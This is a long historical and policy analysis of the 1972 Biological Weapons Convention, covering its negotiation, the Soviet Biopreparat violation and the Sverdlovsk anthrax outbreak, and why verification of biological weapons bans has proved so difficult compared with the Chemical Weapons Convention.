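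These two reasons are compatible, though they seem to conflict. A germ weapon might add little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear weapons but a great deal to that of a country with none. Nixon's public argument obscured that difference.

The third reason was politics at home. Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, emphasises television reports in early 1969 that made more Americans aware of the biological weapons programme. Thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah the year before, and although a nerve agent had killed them, the incident damaged both the chemical and biological programmes. The United States also drew heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

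Nixon's orders, in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), suggest how he balanced these pressures. He gave up biological weapons, which American forces were least likely to use, but kept chemical weapons for retaliation. He also exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, from his promise not to use chemical weapons first.

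The declassified record does not settle which reason mattered most, but it suggests the decision on germ weapons was fairly easy. The NSC meeting of 18 November dealt mainly with chemical warfare, according to the summary in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon had not mentioned toxins (poisons that living things produce) in his announcement, and American agencies reportedly disagreed about whether they counted as chemical or biological. He extended the renunciation to them in February 1970.

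### Why Britain separated germs from gas

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological warfare in 1968. It submitted a draft in July 1969 and a revised one that August. A treaty on gas would have been much harder to negotiate. Armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and several still held big stocks, whereas few governments relied on germ weapons.

The Soviet Union wanted one treaty to cover both germ weapons and gas, and many countries outside the two alliances agreed. A ban on germ weapons alone might take away the pressure to deal with gas, which armies were more likely to use.

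The Soviet Union changed its position on 30 March 1971, when it and its allies submitted their own draft, covering only biological weapons and toxins. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, called this a "sudden change in policy" after two years of Soviet criticism of the British draft. The Soviet draft also committed its parties to negotiate on chemical weapons, so Moscow could say it had not abandoned the larger aim.

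American officials had to guess at the Soviet motive. On the day of the change, Guhin wrote in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* that the Soviet Union apparently assumed the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. A Soviet ambassador had earlier hinted at such a bargain. But the Soviet Union signed the new treaty in 1972, almost three years before the United States ratified the Protocol, so it probably hoped for ratification but did not require it.

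The United States agreed to work from the Soviet text, and the two sides disagreed mainly about the use of biological weapons. Britain had wanted an explicit ban on using them in any circumstances, but the Soviet draft had none. The Americans did not insist on one, reasoning that a country with no such weapons could not use them. They cared more about removing clauses that implied the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

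By 5 August the United States and the Soviet bloc had submitted texts identical apart from the title (Office of the Historian, *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling*, 1971). Twelve countries, now including Britain, sponsored a further version on 28 September. The UN General Assembly commended the treaty in December, and it opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

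The convention took effect on 26 March 1975, after 22 governments had ratified it, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. The US Senate had considered the convention together with the Geneva Protocol, and an argument over tear gas and herbicides delayed both until December 1974, when the Senate approved them unanimously.

The convention has 189 or 190 parties. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 189 as of December 2025. The lower figure fits better with the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* (2024), which counted 187 before those two joined. On the count of 189, Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed, while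 Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified.

### What the treaty requires

Article I commits member states never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, for example with vaccines. The article also bans any weapon, equipment or delivery system built to spread these agents or toxins in war or for another hostile purpose.

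The rule for agents is called the general-purpose criterion because it bans them according to why a country holds them. A list of forbidden germs would have become incomplete as scientists found or made others, and it would have banned many dangerous germs that hospitals need to study. The criterion covers microbes that nobody has yet discovered and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a country cannot escape the ban by making a toxin artificially.

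The treaty does not list research among the activities it bans. It bans governments from developing a biological weapon but does not say where research ends and development begins.

Under Article II, each country must destroy its banned agents, weapons and equipment within nine months of the treaty taking effect, or divert them to peaceful purposes. Diversion avoids wasting useful equipment, but it also lets a former weapons plant keep operating with the same tanks, and the treaty does not require anyone to check what the plant makes.

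Article III, which deals most directly with proliferation, forbids a country to transfer banned items to anyone or to help another state or an international organisation acquire them. Article IV requires each country to prevent banned activities within its own territory, including any by companies and individuals.

If one country suspects another of breaking the convention, it can first ask for consultations under Article V. Under Article VI, it can complain to the UN Security Council and ask it to investigate, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council begins. The complaint should include all possible evidence, but the country may need an investigation to find that evidence.

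Any of the five permanent members can also veto an investigation, including one of itself. Baruch had refused in 1946 to accept a veto over punishment, but the 1972 treaty let the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States stop the Council from even investigating whether a violation had occurred. The British draft would have partly avoided this problem by letting a country that believed an enemy had used germ weapons against it ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. That procedure was dropped along with the ban on use.

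Article VII promises help to a country if the Security Council decides that a violation has put it in danger, so the veto applies here too. According to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), the idea goes back to Britain's 1968 paper. Negotiators dropped it, then restored it near the end of the talks.

Article X protects civilian science. The parties agree to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and according to a United Nations summary (2025), they should apply the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. A company that exports a fermenter may therefore be doing what Article X encourages or what Article III forbids, depending on how the buyer plans to use it.

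### One vaccine laboratory under Article I

Suppose that Veldia, the invented country from earlier sections, has joined the convention and has a state laboratory that works on anthrax. The laboratory has a fermenter for growing bacteria, a chamber where it can spray particles into the air, and a small stock of live anthrax, which it uses to test whether vaccinated animals survive.

| What the laboratory does | Why | Under Article I |
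|---|---|---|
| Grows a small batch of anthrax | To test a vaccine on animals | Lawful |
| Grows a much larger batch | To test several new vaccines after an outbreak | Lawful if the tests need that much |
| Grows the same larger batch | To store it for the army's bombs | Unlawful |
| Builds a sprayer for the chamber | To find out whether masks keep anthrax out | Probably lawful, but hard to tell from weapons work |
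| Builds the same sprayer | To design one for an aircraft | Unlawful |

The laboratory uses the same fermenter for all three batches. A visitor who found the larger batch would have to ask how many vaccines the laboratory was testing, how much anthrax each test needed and who had ordered the work. Quantity is useful evidence because a very large stock would be hard to explain. But Veldia could keep its stock small and rely on quickly growing more in a crisis.

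The sprayer is the harder case, because defence requires some knowledge of attack. Nixon's 1969 orders allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that Americans needed to understand for defence. That was reasonable, since nobody can test a mask without knowing what it has to stop. But a rival that learned of such research could mistake it for a weapons programme, and a government with a real weapons programme could claim that its work was for defence.

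The American consultants of 1946 had avoided questions about purpose by proposing to outlaw the operation itself. The negotiators of 1971 could hardly forbid countries to grow bacteria, so they made legality depend on purpose. They therefore accepted the problem of judging purpose, which had led the consultants to reject inspection of national plants, and they provided no inspectors to deal with it.

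### Why did the negotiators accept this?

In the spring of 1971, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1971) that on-site verification could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". Biological weapons were also of questionable utility. All the American agencies therefore considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

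A procedure is not adequate just because nothing better is available. Kissinger's "hence" is justified only if the weapons were nearly useless, so that cheating would not matter much. He said this in a confidential note to the president, which suggests that officials believed it and were not only saying it to discourage other countries.

Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection helps show what the argument assumed. In the model, if a weapon costs more to develop than a state expects to gain from it, the state will not cheat even when inspectors have no chance of catching it, so inspection is unnecessary.

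This works only if every important party puts a low value on the weapon. Suppose Veldia thinks a secret germ weapon would take 10 points' worth of resources to develop and be worth only 5. It has no reason to cheat. If its neighbour values the weapon at 60, the neighbour gains 50 points by cheating, and the treaty gives Veldia no reliable way to find out. American officials knew what their own government thought of germ weapons, but they had little basis for assuming that Soviet generals agreed, especially as American field trials had suggested that the weapons were valuable.

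Kissinger also argued that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted. Soviet cheating would leave the United States no worse armed than Nixon's renunciation already had, and the United States would benefit if the treaty led even a few countries to keep the promise, while giving up almost no military capability itself. Britain was in a similar position because it had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s.

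This is the strongest of the American arguments, but it leaves out some drawbacks of the treaty. A government can change its own policy at any time, while a treaty makes rearming slower and more embarrassing. The Americans did, however, secure a clause that let them withdraw with three months' notice. A treaty without inspections may also reassure governments more than it should, so that they spend less on defence against germs or on looking for secret programmes. Nixon had ordered the CIA to keep watching other countries' biological programmes, but these were harder to monitor than missiles because satellites could count silos but could not see inside laboratories.

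The treaty could have included weaker checks, such as visits to declared sites or investigations that no country could veto. Neither would have reliably exposed a hidden programme, but they might have made cheating harder. Kissinger left them out when he presented the choice as one between very intrusive inspection and none at all. The Soviet Union would probably have resisted both measures.

### What did people warn about at the time?

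France was the only major Western power that refused to sign the convention because the treaty had no system of international control. France banned biological weapons under its own law in 1972 but joined the convention only in 1984, the same year as China.

There was also some public doubt in Washington about what the Soviet Union would do with its stocks. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a chronology, lists a news report of 31 March 1972, ten days before the signing, with the headline "Laird Exhorts Russia to Destroy Germ Weapons". Laird, the Secretary of Defense, evidently thought that the Soviet Union had such weapons, and the treaty gave his government no means of checking that they had been destroyed.

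In August 1970 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned the Geneva negotiators that molecular biology could lead to far more dangerous weapons than the existing ones. He rightly saw this as a reason to agree on a ban quickly, before armies became interested. But it also undermined the case for doing without inspections. That case assumed the weapons were of doubtful use, and a treaty of unlimited duration would have to hold after that stopped being true.

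In *Ban on Biological Weapons* (1971), Senator Edmund Muskie, chairman of the Senate's arms control subcommittee, told the Senate that he welcomed the August 1971 draft and pointed to its promise of further negotiations on chemical weapons. Those negotiations took until the 1990s, so those who had wanted a single treaty were partly right about gas. Still, insisting on one treaty might well have meant having neither ban for twenty years.

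The deadline for destroying biological weapons passed on 26 December 1975. The next month, the heads of all American federal departments and agencies certified to President Ford that they had complied. By then, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme.

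## How did the Soviet Union break the ban, and why was it not stopped?

The Soviet Union broke the ban by running a huge weapons programme, partly hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. American officials suspected a violation by 1980, but they had no convincing proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow mostly in private and never got into the military laboratories.

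### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928 and at first used disease organisms found in nature. Its leaders approved a massive expansion, based on genetic engineering, at the end of 1971. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972, and the programme violated it from the day it took effect in 1975.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the standard history of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 2012, and Leitenberg (2014) summarises its findings in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The main facilities belonged to the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health and to Biopreparat, which together had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, as well as a military testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls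 it by far the largest such programme any nation has undertaken. A review quoted by the bookseller Abbey's in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says it employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, though it is unclear whether they all worked there at once.

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1973, under a secret 1971 order, and presented it as part of the civilian medical industry. Its real task was weapons research under a plan code-named Ferment, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. The 15th Directorate, a small group in the General Staff, ran the military side of the programme, and the Military-Industrial Commission supervised all of it. Biopreparat gave the military scientific expertise and a respectable cover, but even its managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions. Yet most of what outsiders know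 about the programme comes from people who worked at Biopreparat.

The Soviet Union built at least seven or eight plants for standby production. If its leaders expected a war with the United States, the plants could have started making very large quantities of weapons agents within a year. The plants did not need to hold anything illegal in peacetime, much like the laboratory in Veldia that relied on growing more anthrax in a crisis. An inspector might have found only a factory too big for its stated purpose. The Soviet Union also kept stockpiles, which would have been harder to explain.

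### Why did Soviet leaders approve it?

Russia still keeps the records of the decision secret. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) therefore reconstructs the decision largely from interviews with former Biopreparat scientists, memoirs and what is known about Soviet military planning in general.

Soviet leaders may have thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

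American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its germ programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation had ended by the middle of that year.

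Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the false stories "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He also notes that the stories do not appear in Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, though documents written at least fifteen years later are weak evidence of what persuaded anyone in 1971. Soviet intelligence also never located the supposed American programme, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the United States had really stopped.

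The evidence for institutional interest is better. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, worried that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. Pasechnik, the scientist who defected in 1989, had heard from friends that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new biotechnology for weapons, though Pasechnik had not read the letter. According to another story, Ovchinnikov said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

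General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, also had reason to want a new one. Some of his colleagues thought germ weapons were ineffective and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Nixon's officials thought much the same about American germ weapons. Smirnov could answer his colleagues by pointing to the supposed American programme. Brezhnev took little interest in military detail and left most such decisions to the Ministry of Defence.

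Nearly all the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate, but they knew much more about scientists than about generals, so they may have exaggerated his role.

The low risk of discovery made cheating easier, but it cannot explain why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons, since Britain and the United States faced no inspectors either. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that a working weapon exposes the cheating, as a nuclear test does. But the Soviet Union tested germ weapons on a remote island for years without other governments obtaining proof, so little besides the cost of the programme discouraged it from cheating.

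Scientists and officers who wanted the programme most likely used the American threat to win approval for it, though some of them probably also believed the threat was real.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first press report to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt that October. American analysts then looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found what seemed to be roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site they already suspected of weapons work.

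In March 1980 an American intelligence committee concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records one dissent, from the department itself. The department agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks but did not think the evidence showed that the site was still producing them.

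The Soviet news agency Tass replied that people had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible, because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and livestock had died of it that spring.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on germ weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the official American explanation. People had gone on dying for nearly two months, but the analysts believed that inhaled anthrax made people ill within days, so they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. Meselson doubted the analysts' sources because he saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in their reports. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk also told him that he had noticed nothing unusual.

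Meselson had another reason to be wary of American intelligence. The United States had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in south-east Asia, and investigators including Meselson eventually found the charge unsubstantiated. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, he called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the story. He kept asking to visit the city, and Russia allowed a visit in 1992.

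### Mapping the victims against the wind

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) draws on gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and survivors to find out where the victims had been in early April.

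The researchers knew where 66 patients, including some who survived, had lived and worked, and they mapped where each had probably been during the day. Sixty of the 66 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. Tainted meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and there is no obvious reason why those places would lie in a straight line.

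The researchers then used weather records to date the release. Five victims who lived and worked in other parts of the city had attended a military reserve course next door to Compound 19. The course began on Monday 2 April, and the first patient in the study fell ill on 4 April. Between those two events, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of the day. It seldom blew that way during the rest of the month. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 that Monday.

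| | Soviet account, 1988 | Meselson and colleagues, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Infected animals and their meat | Airborne anthrax from Compound 19 |
| Cases | 96 | 77 documented |
| Deaths | 64 | 66 |
| How the dead caught it | Eating meat | Breathing it in |

The Soviet count of the dead was close to the later one, while the émigré newspaper's estimate of about a thousand was much too high. The American analysts were right about the leak but wrong about the later deaths. Inhaled anthrax can take weeks to make someone ill, and some victims died more than a month after the leak.

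Meselson called the study "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. The study proved where the anthrax came from, but it could not prove a breach of the convention, which lets a country keep anthrax to test vaccines. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been working on a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues said nobody had yet established what work was going on at the site or what had caused the release.

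They also thought the amount that escaped could have been small enough to come from defensive research. American intelligence analysts disputed this. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. In 1998 a Russian general was still denying that there had been an accident.

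### The defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. British and American intelligence agencies already had a good deal of information about the programme, but he was the first senior insider to describe how large it was.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal documents showing that Soviet officials knew the defector Vladimir Pasechnik could expose them. In December 1989 they decided to keep blaming the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested giving the United States some information, but the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet denials. The ministry backed down within a day.

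The British and American ambassadors protested formally on 14 May 1990. (Leitenberg dates the protest to March, but the Soviet letter to Gorbachev about the programme, written on 15 May, supports the May date.) That August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that read "We have no biological weapons."

Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme and lied about it to Western leaders. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before May 1990, when he received a letter about the programme. Hoffman describes the letter as very selective, but after reading it Gorbachev could no longer claim complete ignorance. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions over the next fourteen months when British and American leaders or officials pressed Gorbachev's government to close the programme.

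In January 1991 the Soviet Union let a British and American team into four Biopreparat institutes. The governments had spent so long negotiating the terms that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The hosts kept the visitors out of some rooms by claiming the rooms were under quarantine, and said that test chambers at Pasechnik's old institute were for agricultural work. The visitors left more suspicious than before. In February President Bush reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was still violating the convention, in a passage that Meselson quotes.

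A Soviet team visited four American sites in December 1991. It saw derelict equipment from before 1969 and claimed that the United States had only mothballed its programme. Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side. According to CISSM (2013), he defected in autumn 1992 and confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived their visitors.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral visits

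Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. As president of Russia, he told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true and that the anthrax had come from a military accident. In April he issued a decree promising that Russia would keep to the convention. In May he said in an interview that some of his own experts had tried to hide the programme from him.

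President Yeltsin's confession was very strong evidence, but it did not give him or anyone else control of the laboratories, and he left the officials who had run the programme in their jobs. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow* reported that Russia had not supplied evidence that the work had ended, and that American officials suspected the military of hiding parts of it.

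In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed on a joint statement. Russia said it had stopped offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent, according to a text published by the Federation of American Scientists. It also promised access at any time to non-military sites. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the three governments left military sites to working groups, which would consider reciprocal visits. Leitenberg says Russia committed itself to opening those sites, but the terms of access, the main point of the exercise, still had to be negotiated.

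British and American experts visited five non-military sites between November 1992 and January 1994, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament. At three, they found signs of weapons work after 1975, including large production plants in buildings strengthened against attack. But each round of visits covered a fixed number of sites, and Russia counted neighbouring institutes separately, so the visitors had to give up a visit elsewhere to see the institute next door.

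In early 1994 Russian teams made return visits to three American sites and a British drug company. One of the American sites was the wartime weapons plant in Indiana that Pfizer had taken over. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The Russians found nothing there that dated from after the 1940s. Still, the American government, which had wanted to inspect Russia, now faced a powerful domestic industry that disliked inspections.

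The three governments' working group met only twice, both in 1994, according to Hansard. Britain and the United States described their former weapons programmes in confidence, but Russia's account of its own fell far short of what they expected. Russia also wanted strict limits on how long visitors could stay and what counted as a site. The governments could not agree on access to military laboratories or to sites in other countries, and the talks ended in 1996.

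Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for deliberately wrecking the talks, and Yeltsin for losing interest despite President Clinton's appeals. That is mostly fair, since Russia was the side that had to explain its programme. But the last step in the process was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the United States never answered. American officials had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed.

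Outsiders gained more access through funding than through the agreement. American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work, which let the donors see what the sites were doing. An American team also visited a large anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent. But the three main military laboratories in Russia were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and Leitenberg wrote that year that nobody knew whether or when the programme had definitely ended.

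### Iraq's programme

Iraq also disguised its biological weapons work as civilian. The United Nations inspectors there had far more power than the visitors to Russia, but even they needed four years to get an admission. In July 1995, after inspectors questioned imports of far more laboratory supplies than Iraqi hospitals could use, Iraq conceded that it had produced biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, defected that August.

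Defectors mattered in both countries, but Iraq had just lost a war and had to let the United Nations demolish its main plant, whereas Russia had nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council.

### Detection, proof or the will to act?

Before 1989, the main failure was a lack of proof. The United States detected something at Sverdlovsk within a year, but only because of an accident and a newspaper report, and it still underestimated the programme as a whole. It could not convince even its own leading experts. An international team with the right to enter the city in 1979 might have found the victims and checked the wind direction within weeks, instead of fifteen years later. To show that the work was illegal, the team would also have had to enter Compound 19 and find out what the anthrax was for.

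After Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments had evidence they believed but lacked the will to act on it. They did not take the case to the Security Council, where Moscow could have blocked an investigation. They had good reasons to be careful in 1990. They were negotiating German reunification and nuclear cuts with Gorbachev, and his likely successors included the hardliners who tried to overthrow him the following year. These reasons were weaker after 1992. Russia then needed Western money, and the donors could have pressed harder for access to the military laboratories in return.

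American officials may also have thought the danger was not great enough to justify a crisis. Leitenberg found no evidence that Soviet germ weapons could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. In 1971, American officials had doubted that such weapons were worth much. If they still did, even very good proof might not have persuaded them to endanger an agreement on nuclear missiles.

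## Does the ban work without verification?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no way to detect a determined cheat, and fifty years of attempts to add checks have produced only a yearly exchange of declarations that many countries skip. Yet no government today admits to having biological weapons. The ban is probably one reason, but the weapons are also hard to make and of limited use to most armies.

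### The yearly declarations

In 1986, seven years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the parties agreed to exchange annual reports on their biological work, and in 1991 they expanded what the reports cover. These reports, called confidence-building measures, cover high-containment laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons work since 1946.

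In most years fewer than half of the parties sent a report. The number did not pass 100, out of more than 180 parties, until the 2020s. A country that sends nothing faces no penalty. A small support office in Geneva collects the reports but has no authority to check them. The Soviet Union filed reports from 1987, while Biopreparat was still making weapons.

The declarations have some value, because a government that omits a large laboratory would face questions if another country found it. But they are most informative about countries that have little to hide.

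### The protocol of 2001

In 1991 the parties also asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including satellite images, reviews of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and permanent monitors inside plants. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could strengthen the treaty. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise draft of about 200 pages.

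The draft would have set up an organisation with its own inspectors. Countries would have had to declare their defence programmes, their highest-containment laboratories and certain production plants. To encourage accurate declarations, inspectors would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice. A country that accused another of a violation could have asked for an investigation of a suspect facility, or of an outbreak or attack in the field. A facility investigation could have started only if the organisation's executive council voted for it. The host country could have covered equipment or closed rooms to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

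On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no amendment could save it. The American delegation argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, that visits would endanger commercial secrets and American work on defence against biological weapons, and that the text threatened existing export controls. Of these objections, Wasil and colleagues mention only the risk to commercial secrets, which was important to drug companies.

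Random visits to declared sites could not have found an undeclared plant. Supporters replied that the visits would be combined with investigations, so a cheat would have to either declare a suspicious plant, which inspectors might then visit, or hide it, which would look very bad if foreign intelligence found it. The Soviet Union would have faced this choice with Biopreparat's institutes, which were large and had civilian cover stories. Supporters also pointed out that American chemical companies already accepted more intrusive inspections under another treaty.

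Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had been doing secret defensive research that the protocol might have exposed. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment sold on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The United States said this work was lawful, but it would have been awkward to declare, and an inspector could easily have mistaken it for a weapons programme.

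The Americans were right that the protocol would have been weak at detecting violations. Its greatest advantage was that an accused great power could not have blocked an investigation with a veto, as it can in the Security Council. That would have been a real improvement on the 1972 treaty even if routine inspections had seldom found anything.

Other governments could not carry on without the United States because the talks required consensus. Several delegates wanted to continue, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The talks also faced obstacles besides the American refusal. Some developing countries still wanted looser export controls, and Russia, China and Iran might not all have accepted the final text.

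### Why is biology so hard to inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* sorts technologies into four groups by how easily outsiders can recognise military use and how widely the technology is used.

| | Fairly separate from other activities | Used throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Light inspection is enough and reveals little | Light inspection is enough, so most secrets are safe |
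| Military use is hard to recognise | Close inspection is necessary but exposes few other secrets, as with nuclear technology | Close inspection is necessary and exposes many other secrets, as with modern biotechnology |

The bottom right-hand corner is the "dead zone". Traces of weapon-grade uranium in an ordinary power station would be very suspicious, but traces of anthrax in a vaccine laboratory would not. Inspectors could also learn a lot that had nothing to do with weapons. A sample from a company's fermenter could reveal a valuable strain, and a tour of an army laboratory could reveal which diseases its soldiers have no protection against.

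Suppose that Veldia, the invented country of earlier sections, has 1,000 sites with suitable equipment, one of which makes weapons. Inspectors visit them all, using methods that always flag a weapons site but also flag 5 per cent of innocent ones. They will flag about 51 sites, of which 50 are innocent. Those 50 will have to open their records and defend their research, and Veldia can plausibly say that the guilty site is another false alarm.

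Better technology would help if it reduced the false alarms, and some equipment is stronger evidence of a weapons programme than a fermenter. Machines that dry germs and grind them into particles small enough to inhale are less common, though makers of biological pesticides use similar ones. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) concludes that the treaty's definition of a weapon is sound and that its critical weakness is the difficulty of proving malicious intent. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) considers lists of germs and inspections of buildings increasingly inadequate. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible.

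### The chemical ban, which has inspectors

Chemistry is also dual-use, and the chemical industry is enormous, yet governments agreed in 1993 to a Chemical Weapons Convention with extensive inspections. The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, watches countries destroy their weapons and investigates alleged attacks.

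The comparison suggests that inspectors can check a dual-use technology even when it is in wide civilian use. A ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify than one on biological weapons, partly because of the quantities involved. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and inspectors can compare the tonnes of an ingredient that enter a plant with the tonnes that leave it. Germs multiply, so knowing how much anthrax a laboratory held last month is little help in estimating how much it could have next week. Nerve agents also need some ingredients with few civilian uses, which the Chemical Weapons Convention lists. And several countries had large chemical stockpiles in 1993, so inspectors had an obvious job to do.

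Verification worked well for declared stocks of chemical weapons. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023 under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Nobody can be nearly as confident about what happened to the Soviet stocks of biological weapons.

Inspectors had less success with governments willing to lie. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. The other parties suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, a mild penalty for gassing civilians, and Russia blocked anything stronger in the Security Council.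 After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors to look for what he had kept.

Russia said in September 2017 that it had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical it was, but nobody could establish through the convention who had sent it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the chemical it believes killed the opposition activist Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

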